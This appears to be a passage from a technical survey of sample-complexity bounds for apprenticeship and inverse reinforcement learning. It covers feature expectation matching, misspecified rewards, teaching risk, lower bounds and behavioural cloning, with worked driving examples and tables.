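At each of H steps, the model and reality may diverge with probability ε, and the difference in reward from then on is at most HR_max. To keep the total error within a tolerance α, ε has to shrink in proportion to 1/H² and η in proportion to 1/H. The number of teacher trials in the theorem therefore grows as |S|³|A|H⁵R_max³/α³, multiplied by a constant of 4,096 and a logarithmic factor. For 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, a maximum reward of 1 and α = 1, that is about 5 × 10¹⁶ trials, which would take some 17 billion years if each trial were a ten-second drive. The theorem is valuable because it shows that the number of trials is polynomial, but the bound is too large to use for planning data collection.

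Unlike Syed and Schapire's sketch, the 2005 method also lets the learner try out its policies:

1. Record the teacher's trials and fit a model to them.
2. Plan a nearly optimal policy for the model.
3. Run it several times in the real environment.
4. If its average reward is within α/2 of the teacher's, stop. Otherwise, add the new recordings to the data and refit the model.

The learner never explores on purpose. If a policy does well in the model but worse than the teacher in reality, the model must have overestimated the policy's value. By the Simulation Lemma, the policy must have visited poorly modelled state-action pairs, so the failed trials supply the data the model lacked. Such failures can happen only a limited number of times, and the bound on the number of rounds grows with the same powers of |S|, |A|, H and 1/α as the number of teacher trials.

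Abbeel and Ng wanted to avoid deliberate exploration because they worked on autonomous helicopters. Their first crash happened when a human pilot explored the limits of the controls too aggressively and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air. For continuous systems whose next state is linear in known features of the current state and in the control input, their bounds depend on the dimension of the state instead of the number of states.

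The stopping test in step 4 requires a known reward. For feature expectation matching, a designer could instead compare the learner's measured feature totals with the expert's, but the 2005 theorem does not cover that version.

### Using a simulator

A simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action can replace most of this data. The learner can query it about situations the expert never met, while the demonstrations only have to supply the expert's feature totals. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, show that a logarithmic number of demonstrations is then enough:

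m = 8 ln(4k/δ)/ε², each of length H = ln(2/ε)/(1 − γ).

They multiply all values by 1 − γ, so ε here is the normalised accuracy. They also assume that the true cost (the negative of a reward) is a weighted average of k known costs, so the designer must know the sign of each feature's weight. With ε = 0.1 in the running example, the theorem requires 5,673 demonstrations of 30 seconds each. If the signs are unknown, the enlarged list of 31 features raises the number to 6,253.

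The algorithm doesn't call a planner. It describes the learner's occupancy as a mixture of n_μ distributions over state-action pairs that the designer supplies, and the value function as a weighted sum of n_u known functions. In each round it makes three simulator calls and takes a small step in the mixture probabilities, the value-function weights and the cost weights. The number of rounds is the larger of

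O( β²n_μ log(1/δ)/((1 − γ)²ε²) ) and O( β√(n_μ³ log(1/δ))/((1 − γ)ε) ),

where β ≥ 2 limits the size of the value function. With n_μ = 100 and β = 2, the first expression is about 12 million in the running example, ignoring the constant, so the learner makes about 36 million simulator calls.

The guarantee has a further term for occupancies and value functions that the chosen building blocks cannot represent. It can be as large as

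2/(1 − γ) × (β × occupancy error + value error).

At γ = 0.9 and β = 2, errors of 0.01 in each can add 0.6 to the normalised loss, six times the tolerance. The value error is also defined for the policy that the algorithm returns, which the designer doesn't know in advance. If the value-function features meet an extra condition, which Kamoutsi and colleagues call coherence, they only need to represent the best value function for one particular set of cost weights.

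Neither formula contains the number of states, but the dependence returns if the designer eliminates the representation term by using a separate building block for every state and every state-action pair. In that case, n_μ is |S||A|. The paper limits the Euclidean length of the value-function weights to β/√n_u, so β must be about |S| for the class to include every possible value function. The bound on simulator calls then grows as |S|³|A|, the same power as in the expert-only result, although the data no longer has to come from the expert.

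### Learning by interaction

A real car can't restart from an arbitrary state. It has to drive there, and it may have to drive badly while it learns. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) therefore measures regret, the learner's total shortfall against the expert over K episodes under the single cost function that makes this total largest.

In each episode, their learner runs its current policy, then takes one small step to improve the policy and another to change the cost function against it. The policy update uses optimistic estimates, which encourage exploration by making rarely tried actions look attractive. Like the method of Kamoutsi and colleagues, their method avoids solving a full planning problem in every round.

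The regret is O(√K) plus a term that is proportional to K and depends on the number of demonstrations. Dividing by K gives the average loss of a policy drawn at random from the K episodes. The part of this loss due to the unknown environment falls as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. Running more episodes does not reduce the part due to the demonstrations.

The theorem applies to a finite set of states and allows any cost between 0 and 1 for each state, action and time step, so it does not use a short list of features. Shani and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on simulated control tasks, where it performed about as well as generative adversarial imitation learning, a widely used method that trains a classifier to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's.

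Li and colleagues collect bounds from several later papers and list demonstrations and interaction separately. The table gives three of these bounds, without constants and logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the episode length, and ε is the tolerated loss when the total reward of an episode is at most 1. The numbers in brackets are for S = 100, A = 5, H = 10, d = 15 and ε = 0.1.

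| Assumption about the environment | Expert demonstrations | Episodes of interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Finite states, deterministic expert | √H S/ε (3,200) | H S²A/ε² (50 million) |
| Transitions linear in d known features | d/ε² (1,500) | H²d³/ε² (34 million) |
| Transitions a weighted combination of d known models | H d²/ε² (225,000) | H²d³/ε² (34 million) |

The first row still depends on the number of states in both columns. The second row does not, but it assumes that the features determine the transition probabilities as well as the reward. The 15 driving features almost certainly don't meet that condition. They record only the closest car in the current lane, so they can't predict whether a lane change will lead to a collision.

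Li and colleagues' own 2025 method allows more general environments. It keeps every transition model that fits the learner's experience nearly as well as the best-fitting one. A separate procedure adjusts the reward so that the expert's demonstrations score higher than the learner's episodes. The method then picks the pairing of a policy with one of the remaining models that has the highest value under that reward, runs the policy for one episode and repeats. It outputs a mixture that gives equal probability to each policy it has run.

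The number of demonstrations needed grows as σ_E² log|R|/ε², where σ_E² is the variance of the expert's total reward and |R| is the size of the reward class. The number of practice episodes needed grows as σ²d_E log|P|/ε², where σ² is the variance of the total reward under the relevant policies, |P| is the size of the class of transition models, and d_E measures how hard that class is to explore. A larger class of transition models therefore requires more practice episodes but no more demonstrations. For a reward that is linear in k features, log|R| is roughly proportional to k, so this bound on demonstrations is weaker than the one from matching feature totals directly, which grows as ln k.

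Li and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Moulin and co-authors for discounted tasks in which the learner sees only the expert's states and the environment's transitions are linear in d features. Apart from logarithms and a scale factor, the number of demonstrations grows as 1/((1 − γ)²ε²) and the amount of interaction as d³/((1 − γ)^4.5 ε²). Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 with ε fixed multiplies the number of demonstrations by 100 and the amount of interaction by about 32,000.

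## When the true reward is not linear in the features

The guarantees so far assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the designer has listed. Real preferences are often conditional. A driver may not mind following another car closely in the slower lanes but dislike it in the left lane, and no weights on "left lane" and "close to another car" can express that preference. A learner can therefore match every feature total and still earn less than the expert.

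### The extra loss

The true reward can always be split into a weighted sum of the features and a residual e(s), the part that the weighted sum gets wrong:

R(s) = w · φ(s) + e(s).

The representation error ε_R is the largest absolute residual in any state, for the weights within the budget that make this largest value as small as possible. Adding up discounted rewards gives the value of a policy as

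V(π) = w · μ(π) + E[ Σₜ γᵗ e(sₜ) ].

The residual contributes at most ε_R per step in either direction, so the last term lies between −ε_R/(1 − γ) and +ε_R/(1 − γ). In the worst case, it is at the top of this range for the expert and at the bottom for the learner. If matching limits the loss on the linear part to ε, then

V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ ε + 2ε_R/(1 − γ).

Abbeel and Ng state the extra loss as O(‖ε‖∞), where ε is the residual. This is correct for a fixed discount factor, but it omits the dependence on the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). A residual of 0.01 can add 0.2 to the loss at γ = 0.9 and 2 at γ = 0.99, though both are 2 per cent of the largest possible total reward. A designer who tolerates a loss that is a fixed fraction of that maximum can therefore keep the same features as the horizon grows, but keeping the total loss fixed when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 requires a residual ten times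 smaller.

The factor 2/(1 − γ) can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose a car comes to a fork. One road leads to a state that the car never leaves, where it earns +r at every step, and the other leads to a similar state where it earns −r. The only feature equals 1 everywhere. The best weight is 0, halfway between the two rewards, so ε_R = r. Every policy has a feature total of 10, so a learner that takes the −r road matches the feature total of an expert who takes the +r road.

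If rewards depend only on the state, both drivers earn the same at the fork, and the loss is 2γr/(1 − γ). With r = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the loss is 0.9. Abbeel and Ng's method also allows rewards and features that depend on the action. If choosing a road immediately earns +r or −r, the loss is the full 2r/(1 − γ) = 1, which equals the tolerance in the running example.

More demonstrations do not reduce this loss. Every demonstration has a feature total of exactly 10, so one is enough to give the expert's total without error. The demonstrations also show which road the expert took, but the method discards that information when it reduces them to feature totals.

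The same loss can occur in the driving task. Suppose the true reward is −0.2 for each second spent one car length behind another car in the left lane, and 0 otherwise. The best weighted sum starts from 0.05, subtracts 0.1 in the left lane and subtracts another 0.1 at one car length:

| | True reward | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Other lane, open road | 0 | 0.05 |
| Other lane, one length behind | 0 | −0.05 |
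| Left lane, open road | 0 | −0.05 |
| Left lane, one length behind | −0.2 | −0.15 |

Every row is off by 0.05. No other weights do better, because a weighted sum gives following closely the same effect in every lane. The two effects differ by 0.2 in the true reward, so the sizes of the four errors must add up to at least 0.2.

Now suppose the expert spends half the time on open road in the left lane and half one length behind another car in the right lane. The learner spends half the time one length behind another car in the left lane and half on open road in the right lane. Both have a total of 5 for each lane and 5 for following at one length, but the expert earns 0 and the learner earns −1.

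### What a residual does to the number of demonstrations

In the combined error budget of Syed and Schapire, errors in planning, feature totals and truncation account for 0.25 of the tolerated loss of 1. The residual adds 2ε_R/(1 − γ), which leaves less room for the errors from using finitely many demonstrations and rounds. With ε_R = 0.01, the remainder falls from 0.75 to 0.55, so ε′ falls from 0.25 to 0.183. The theorem then requires 38,065 demonstrations instead of 20,471, and 36,257 rounds instead of 19,498. The last column gives the count for the exact linear program, which has only truncation and sampling errors besides the residual.

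| ε_R | Extra loss | Demonstrations, theorem as printed | Demonstrations, exact linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20,471 | 1,580 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 38,065 | 2,611 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 93,996 | 5,118 |
| 0.03 | 0.6 | 511,755 | 14,216 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The count grows without limit as ε_R approaches 0.0375 for the theorem and 0.045 for the linear program, because at those values the fixed errors leave none of the tolerance for sampling error.

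A representation error can also come from a budget that is too small. Suppose the true reward has a weight of 0.6 on the right lane and −0.6 on collisions. This reward is linear, but its absolute weights add up to 1.2. Under a budget of 1, the best allowed weights are 0.5 and −0.5, which leaves a representation error of 0.1 and a possible extra loss of 2. Raising the budget to 1.2 removes this loss. The number of demonstrations grows with the square of the budget, so it rises only from 1,280 to 1,843. A designer should therefore consider whether the budget is too small before adding features.

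The learner can't determine ε_R from the demonstrations because it never sees the reward. The designer has to judge how far the best weighted sum of features could be from the true reward in a situation, much as they have to judge the weight budget.

### Where the residual matters

The bound assumes that the expert and the learner spend all their time in different states, with the residual at opposite extremes. An exact expression for the extra loss shows when it is smaller. Let x_E(s) and x_L(s) be the occupancies of the expert and the learner, the discounted shares of time that they spend in state s. Grouping the discounted residuals by state gives

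extra loss = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ (x_E(s) − x_L(s)) e(s).

Only differences in occupancy count. Let D be half the sum of the absolute differences |x_E(s) − x_L(s)|, which is the share of time that the two drivers spend differently. Both occupancies add up to 1, so the learner's surplus in some states equals its shortfall in others, and each adds up to D. The extra loss is therefore at most

D × (e_max − e_min)/(1 − γ) ≤ 2Dε_R/(1 − γ),

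where e_max and e_min are the largest and smallest residuals. If the learner's time differs from the expert's by 10 per cent, a representation error of 0.05 costs at most 0.1 instead of 1.

A large residual also does little harm in states that both drivers rarely visit. Suppose the true reward includes a penalty of 1 for driving through roadworks, which no feature records. The best fit errs by 0.5 in some states, and the uniform bound allows an extra loss of 10. If each driver spends at most 1 per cent of the time in roadworks, the extra loss is at most 0.1. The residual can even be large in states they visit often, as long as its average over the expert's time is close to its average over the learner's. This is plausible when the residual depends on something that neither driver controls, such as the weather.

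Two policies can match on every feature and still have very different occupancies. In the lane example, the two drivers have identical totals for all 15 features but are never in the same kind of situation, so D is 1.

Making the weighted sum accurate in the states the expert visits is not enough either. At the fork, a weight of r on the constant feature reproduces the reward on the good road exactly, but it makes the fitted reward on the bad road too high by 2r, and the learner can still lose 2r/(1 − γ).

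*Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) assumes a known class of action-value functions, which give the expected total reward after taking an action in a state, instead of a class of rewards. If the class is accurate only to within some uniform error, the performance bound grows by a term of the same order. The paper leaves open whether accuracy on the state-action pairs the expert visits would be enough.

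### Features that the learner lacks

A residual often arises because the learner can't observe a feature that matters to the expert. For example, a human driver may react to high-level features of a scene, while the car has only cameras and distance sensors. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) bounds the loss in this case.

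They assume that the true reward is w · φ(s) with weights of Euclidean length 1, but that the learner sees only Aφ(s). The matrix A, which they call the learner's worldview, may select some of the features or combine several into one. Some changes in the feature totals are invisible through A. The teaching risk ρ is the largest reward that an invisible change of length 1 can produce:

ρ = max w · v over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1.

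This equals the length of the part of w that lies in the invisible directions. It is 0 if the learner sees everything that affects the reward and 1 if it sees nothing that does.

Suppose the learner matches the expert's totals, as it sees them, to within a Euclidean distance of ε. Then its loss is less than

ε/σ + ρ × diam,

where diam is the largest distance between the true feature totals of any two policies. The number σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches a vector that has no invisible part. It is 1 if A simply selects features.

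To prove the bound, Haug and colleagues split the gap between the learner's and expert's feature expectations into a visible and an invisible part. The visible part is shorter than ε/σ, since otherwise its length after applying A would be at least ε. Because the weights have length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that this part lowers the reward by less than ε/σ. The invisible part is no longer than the whole gap, which is at most diam, and it lowers the reward by at most ρ per unit of length.

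Suppose the true weights in the driving task are 0.8 on the right lane and −0.6 on collisions, and the learner has no collision feature. Then ρ is 0.6. No two policies are more than 20 apart in the driving features, so the theorem limits the loss to 12 + ε. This is a weak guarantee, because the largest possible loss under this reward is 14.

A small change to the proof halves the main term. The part of the gap not captured by the features depends only on collisions, and collision totals differ by at most 10, so replacing diam by 10 gives 6 + ε. The residual bound has the same main term. Without the collision feature, a collision looks the same as an open road, so the best fit subtracts 0.3 in both cases. This leaves a representation error of 0.3, which makes the main term 2 × 0.3/0.1 = 6.

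The teaching risk can also be high when there is no danger. If the learner lacks the right-lane feature instead, ρ is 0.8. But the five position totals always add up to 10, so a learner that matches the other four exactly also matches the right lane. If the vector of the other four gaps has Euclidean length ε, the right-lane gap is at most 2ε. The risk is high anyway because the definition of ρ counts every invisible direction, including those in which no two policies can differ.

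Haug and colleagues give an example in which the best demonstration is a poor way to teach. Five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, before the weights are scaled to length 1. The agent starts in a random cell and must move left or right at each step. The learner's only feature indicates whether the agent is in the middle cell, so the teaching risk is 1.

The optimal policy goes to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells. Its mirror image does the same on the left and has the same total for the middle cell, so the learner can't tell them apart. At γ = 0.9, the first policy earns 6.20 and the second −6.20. The teacher can limit how badly the learner does by demonstrating a worse policy, which goes to the middle and alternates between the third and fourth cells. This policy earns 2.09, and the only other deterministic policy that matches it earns −2.09.

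They also prove that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, an optimal policy looks suboptimal to the learner under every reward built from its own features. The proof assumes the attainable feature totals form a solid with a smooth surface. In a finite task they form a polytope, and a policy at a corner stays optimal when the weights change slightly, so an optimal policy can still look optimal to the learner even when the teaching risk is above zero. The result matters for methods that, unlike feature expectation matching, assume the expert is optimal.

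In experiments, learners often did much better than the bound. Haug and colleagues used a 20-by-20 grid with 100 features, one for each two-by-two block, and random reward weights. They gave the learner between 1 and 100 random combinations of these features, with five random sets for each number, and ran Abbeel and Ng's projection method. As the theory suggests, performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, but many learners with a fairly high risk also did well. Learners reached high performance more easily when the discount factor was closer to 1. Haug and colleagues' explanation is that a patient learner only needs to find some rewarding place, even a distant one, while an impatient learner has to know where the nearby ones are.

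The paper's remedy is to teach the learner new features, for instance by installing a sensor. In each round, the teacher picks the available feature that reduces the teaching risk most. In 100 random grids with 70 available features each, this worked better than adding features at random. Simulating the learner with every candidate feature and choosing the one with the best result worked slightly better still, but took far more computing time.

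However, the teacher must know the true weights to calculate the teaching risk, so the measure suits a teacher who knows the reward but can only communicate certain features. A designer who does not know the reward can still consider how much weight an unrecorded feature could plausibly have.

### Adding features

Abbeel and Ng point out that the linear assumption is not very restrictive when the set of features is rich enough. In the lane example, adding one feature that equals 1 when the car is one length behind another car in the left lane, with a weight of −0.2, reproduces the true reward exactly.

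Adding features requires few extra demonstrations as long as the weight budget still holds, because the number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of k. Adding a 16th feature raises the largest-gap count from 1,280 to 1,293. Adding instead a feature for every combination of the five positions and ten distances brings k to 65 and the count to 1,573. With these features, the learner must match how often each distance occurs in each lane, so its occupancy also moves closer to the expert's, which reduces the performance loss from any remaining residual.

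With more features, though, the absolute weights may have a larger sum. Suppose the designer uses one feature for each of the 55 combinations of position and distance, counting "no car in range" as an eleventh distance. These features can represent any reward that depends only on position and distance. If each combination can be worth anything between −1 and 1, the absolute weights may sum to as much as 55. The number of demonstrations is then multiplied by 55², which gives about 4.7 million.

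The car is in only one combination at a time, so the more careful argument for the gridworld also applies here. A solver that minimises the sum of the absolute gaps, instead of the largest gap, needs about 39,000 demonstrations, which is still 25 times the logarithmic count.

The same choice arises in the extreme case of one feature per state-action pair. For a task with 100 states and 5 actions, k is 500:

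| Assumption about the reward | Method | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute weights add up to at most 1 | Largest gap | 1,981 |
| Any reward between −1 and 1 | Largest gap, budget of 500 | 495 million |
| Any reward between −1 and 1 | Sum of the gaps | 246,000 |

Few tasks satisfy the assumption in the first row, under which the average pair is worth between −0.002 and 0.002. Without this assumption, doubling the number of states nearly doubles the last figure.

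Counting policies instead of features gives a similar result. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, consider a learner that knows the transition probabilities and has to choose from a finite list Π of policies. Their procedure picks the policy whose distribution over state-action pairs is closest to the expert's recordings, judged by the test function that separates the two most clearly. With probability at least 1 − δ, for rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

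3/(1 − γ) × min ‖d_π − d_E‖₁ + Õ( 1/(1 − γ) × √((ln|Π| + ln(1/δ))/N) ),

where d_π and d_E are the state-action distributions of a listed policy and of the expert, N is the number of recorded state-action pairs, and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

The first term is zero if the expert's policy is on the list. If the list contains every deterministic policy, ln|Π| is |S| ln|A|, which is about 161 for 100 states and 5 actions. The amount of data needed then grows with the number of states but only logarithmically with the number of actions. The procedure shows what is statistically possible, but searching 5¹⁰⁰ policies one by one is computationally infeasible.

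The first term covers the mismatch that arises when the learner can't behave as the expert does, perhaps because the expert sees more of the road. Adding reward features does not help with this mismatch, which is separate from a badly fitted reward.

### Choosing from a list of nonlinear rewards

A designer who can list plausible rewards can use each one as a feature. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how to treat a finite class of arbitrary rewards as a linear problem in this way. If the true reward is on the list, it has a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0 on all the others, so the absolute weights add up to 1, however complicated the rewards are.

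For N candidate rewards with values between 0 and 1, the largest-gap count therefore applies with N in place of k. In the running example, a million candidates require 3,501 demonstrations. The candidates can include rewards with thresholds, products and exceptions, such as a penalty for leaving the road unless a collision was about to happen. The guarantee also covers any weighted average of the candidates. If the true reward is only within ε_R of one of them, the extra loss of 2ε_R/(1 − γ) applies again.

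Joshi and colleagues study single-step tasks, such as answering a question that has many correct answers. They map their setting onto Syed and Schapire's and believe the earlier theorem can be adapted to give the logarithmic count for single-step tasks. For multi-step tasks, the count above follows from the usual argument about feature totals, which doesn't require the features to be simple.

For answers that are either right or wrong, they give a learner that shows where the logarithm comes from. It starts with a weight of 1 on every candidate reward. For each question, it gives the answer with the largest total weight of candidates that count it as correct. It then sees a demonstrated correct answer and updates the weights:

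1. Remove every candidate that counts the demonstrated answer as wrong.
2. Double the weight of each remaining candidate that counts the learner's own answer as wrong.

The learner never finds out whether its own answer was right. Because it chose the answer with the most support, the weight doubled in step 2 is no larger than the weight that step 1 removed from candidates that supported its answer, so the total weight can't grow. The true reward's weight doubles each time the learner is wrong. After n mistakes it is 2ⁿ, which can't exceed the initial total of N. The learner therefore makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or 19 with a million candidates.

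Computing time is the main obstacle. A straightforward implementation stores and updates a weight for every candidate, so time and memory grow in proportion to N. Joshi and colleagues count a reward model with P 32-bit parameters as a class of up to 2³²ᴾ candidates. With only 20 parameters, the demonstration count is 89,461, but the list of candidates would have 2⁶⁴⁰ entries, far too many to store.

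Rounding the parameters more coarsely shortens the list. If each of the 20 parameters can take only ten values, there are 10²⁰ candidates and the count falls to 9,949. The list is still too long to store, and the rounding creates a representation error. Joshi and colleagues leave open which continuous reward classes can be learned from demonstrations, how many demonstrations they would need, and which reward class to use in practice.

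### Experiments with wrong and redundant features

*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the reward features are wrong. In its problem, one agent, the leader, sets the insulation and airflow of a building with eight zones. A second agent, the follower, then controls the heating and cooling according to its own reward. The leader doesn't know this reward, so it infers one from the follower's behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning and uses it to predict how the follower will respond to a change in the building.

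The follower's true reward is a sum of squared temperature deviations and control effort, each with its own weight. The authors varied the features available to the leader and measured the leader's total discounted reward, where values closer to zero are better. Deviations are in brackets:

| Features used to infer the follower's reward | Leader's total reward |
|---|---|
| Correct features | −129.59 (0.88) |
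| Squares only, when the true reward also contains products of temperatures | −129.45 (2.33) to −128.40 (1.68) |
| Three heaviest temperature weights fixed at their true values | −141.43 (2.50) |
| Three least informative weights fixed at wrong values | −129.94 (1.94) |
| Two redundant features added | −131.84 (1.60) |
| Five redundant features added | −130.92 (0.99) |
| No allowance for the follower's response | −153.21 |

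Leaving out the products did not visibly worsen the results, and adding redundant features worsened them only slightly. The second finding is consistent with the number of demonstrations needed growing logarithmically with the number of features, although the experiment didn't vary the number of demonstrations. The comparison for missing products is less direct because those runs also changed the follower's true reward.

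Fixing three weights at 1, when their true values were 8, 3 and 8, also made almost no difference. These weights belonged to the features that varied least in the recorded behaviour. The occupancy formula predicts a similar effect for feature matching, since an error in the reward has little effect where the expert and the learner hardly differ. Kusaka and colleagues attribute the result to their method, which ignores directions in feature space along which the data barely vary.

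The largest drop came from a condition with no representation error. The authors fixed the three heaviest weights, which made up about 80 per cent of the total weight on temperatures, at their true values. They attribute the drop to the restriction on which weights the method could adjust.

These results come from a few runs in one simulated building. The text reports five random seeds per condition, but the figure caption reports three for the runs with wrong features. The experiments also measure the leader's reward, not the loss of a learner that imitates the follower, so a small drop in that reward does not imply a small loss relative to the expert.

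## Lower bounds, faster rates and the comparison with behavioural cloning

The driving task needs at most 1,280 demonstrations if the learner minimises the largest gap exactly, but another method might need fewer. How many fewer depends mainly on whether the expert acts at random. If so, the number of demonstrations needed grows as 1/ε² for every method. If the expert is deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state, the number can grow as slowly as 1/ε, but feature expectation matching in its usual form does not achieve this rate.

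### Why a random expert is expensive

Suppose a driver picks the left or right lane at the start of each drive and stays there. One lane gives a true reward of 1 per second, and the learner doesn't know which. One possible expert picks the right lane with probability just above 0.6, and another picks it with probability just below 0.4.

With a tolerance of 1 out of 10, the learner's frequency of using the rewarded lane may be at most 0.1 below the expert's. A learner watching the first expert must choose the right lane more than half the time if that lane is rewarded, and a learner watching the second must choose it less than half the time if the left lane is rewarded. No single policy meets both requirements, so the learner must work out which expert it is watching.

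Each demonstration amounts to one toss of a biased coin. The best test chooses the expert that the majority favours, and it takes about 67 demonstrations to identify either expert with probability 0.95. For ε = 0.1, the two probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, and the test takes about 6,800 demonstrations. The observed share has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√m for m demonstrations, so telling apart experts ten times as close together takes a hundred times as many demonstrations.

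Longer recordings or a perfect model of the traffic would not help, because neither adds samples of the expert's random choice. Asking the expert to choose again adds one sample per question. The learner could do without these samples only if the expert could state the probability of each choice.

The factor ln k is also unavoidable if the guarantee has to cover every weight vector at once. Suppose each of 15 features depends on its own coin, which the expert tosses before every drive. The learner has to estimate the bias of all 15 coins accurately, which takes about 180 demonstrations. With 1,000 features it takes about 370. The difference between 180 and 1,280 is a constant factor, and most of it arises because the proof allows only half the tolerance for sampling error.

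*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* proves a general version for episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. For any learning method, there is an expert and a reward for which the loss is at least c√(σ²/m) with probability at least 1/8, where c is a constant. The variance σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the reward, and can be as large as H². The number of demonstrations must therefore grow as H²/ε² in the worst case, as in the largest-gap formula. The construction needs only three states, two actions and two candidate policies, and the bound also applies to methods that query the expert during learning.

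This is compatible with the bound in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which applies to the loss averaged over all the data sets the learner might have received. The paper shows that a learner that copies the recorded proportions of actions in each state has an expected loss of order |S|H² ln(m)/m, even if the expert is random. In the lane example, the learner's share is too high as often as it is too low, so its expected loss is zero. With 100 demonstrations from a driver who picks each lane half the time, about 2 per cent of runs still have a loss above 1.

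### What a deterministic expert leaves unknown

One visit to a state is enough to reveal a deterministic expert's action there, so the learner only has to worry about states that no demonstration covers. Suppose a fraction q of drives start at roadworks, where the expert always goes left or always goes right. The correct choice earns 10 over the drive and the other earns 0. The m demonstrations all miss the roadworks with probability (1 − q)ᵐ, and the learner then has to guess. Averaged over the two possible experts, its expected loss is

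5q(1 − q)ᵐ.

This is largest at q = 1/(m + 1), where it is about 1.8/m. Reducing the expected loss to 0.1 therefore takes about 18 demonstrations, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 180, which is ten times as many rather than a hundred times.

### How matching copies the environment's noise

Feature expectation matching doesn't benefit from a deterministic expert in this way, because the averages it matches also depend on randomness in the environment. Suppose a driver can take one of three roads. The first is always clear, the second always has a queue, and the third has a queue on half the days. The expert always takes the third road. The only feature equals 1 while the car is in a queue, and the true reward is −1 for each second in a queue.

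If six of ten demonstrations happen to fall on bad days, the average share of time in a queue is 0.6. The learner can reproduce that figure by taking the second road on a fifth of its drives and the third road on the rest. Any other mixture that matches the average also spends 60 per cent of its time in queues, compared with the expert's true 50 per cent, so the loss is 1. (In the earlier bridge example, the learner couldn't reproduce the random imbalance between the lanes, so no harm came of it.)

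The learner needs about 96 demonstrations for the average to fall within 0.1 of the true share with probability 0.95, and about 9,600 for it to fall within 0.01 with the same probability. A learner that copied the expert's choice of road would have no loss after a single demonstration.

Telling the learner which road the expert took does not fully solve the problem. If we add a feature for each road, always taking the third road leaves a gap of 0.1 in the queue feature and none in the others. A solver that minimises the largest gap will instead take the second road on one drive in 15, although the expert never takes that road in the demonstrations. This reduces the largest gap to 0.067, but the solver loses 0.33.

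Rajaraman and colleagues identify the same weakness in methods that match whole distributions over states and actions. They conjecture that such methods can't in general reach a loss of order 1/m, because they may choose a different action even in a state where the demonstrations include the expert's action.

### Simulating the recorded actions

A learner that knows the environment can remove much of this noise. Once it has seen the expert take the third road, it can calculate that the road has a queue half the time, however often a queue appeared in the demonstrations. It needs the recorded outcomes only in situations where it doesn't know what the expert would do.

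Mimic-MD, the method that Rajaraman and colleagues propose for a deterministic expert in a known environment, applies this idea step by step:

1. Split the m demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. Require the learner to copy the expert's action wherever the first half shows it.
3. In the second half, find the drives that enter a state missing from the first half, and record how often they reach each state and action from then on.
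4. Choose the learner's remaining actions so that its own probabilities of these events come as close as possible to the recorded frequencies.

The second half is needed because the first contains no information about the states it missed. The gain comes from matching only rare events. A drive enters an unfamiliar state with probability of order |S|H/m. An estimate from m drives of the frequency of an event with probability p is typically off by √(p/m), which equals √(|S|H)/m when p = |S|H/m. The error therefore shrinks as 1/m instead of 1/√m.

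The expected loss of Mimic-MD is at most of order

min( H√(|S|/m), |S|H^(3/2)/m ).

With 100 states, ten steps and a tolerated loss of 1, the second expression gives about 3,200 demonstrations, ignoring constants. Reducing the tolerance to 0.1 raises this to about 32,000, whereas the number given by the largest-gap formula for 15 features rises from 1,280 to 127,939. Mimic-MD also works for any reward between 0 and 1 in each state, not only for weighted sums of features.

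Step 4 is the computational obstacle, because it optimises a polynomial whose degree equals the episode length, and no efficient method exists for such problems in general. An approximate solution is enough, since an error in step 4 adds only the same amount to the loss.

Swamy, Rajaraman and Peng (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, use simulation more directly. Their method runs the expert's recorded actions many times in a random simulator to get a smoother estimate of where the expert goes, then matches that estimate. In the road example, 10,000 simulated drives on the third road would estimate the queue share with a standard deviation of 0.005. For finite state spaces and for linear function approximation, they prove that the loss is of order min(H^(3/2)/m, H/√m), under weaker assumptions than earlier work.

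Neither method removes the randomness in the expert's choices. If the driver tosses a coin to choose the road, the simulator can show what happens on each road but not how often the driver takes it. Likewise, the variance σ² in the lower bound measures only the randomness that comes from the driver's choices. It is 25 for a driver who picks the rewarded lane half the time and 0 for the driver on the third road, although that driver's total reward also has a variance of 25.

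### Lower bounds under different assumptions

The table gives the number of demonstrations that every method needs in the worst case, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The numbers in brackets are for S = 100 states, H = 10 steps, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1.

| Source | Expert | Environment | Reward scale | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaraman and colleagues | Deterministic | S states, unknown; queries to the expert allowed | 0 to 1 per step | SH²/ε (10,000) |
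| Rajaraman and colleagues | Deterministic | S states, known | 0 to 1 per step | SH/ε (1,000) |
| *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* | Deterministic and optimal | Two states, known; queries allowed | 0 to 1 per step | H/ε (10) |
| *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* | Random | Three states; queries allowed | 0 to 1 per step | σ²/ε², with σ² up to H² (100) |
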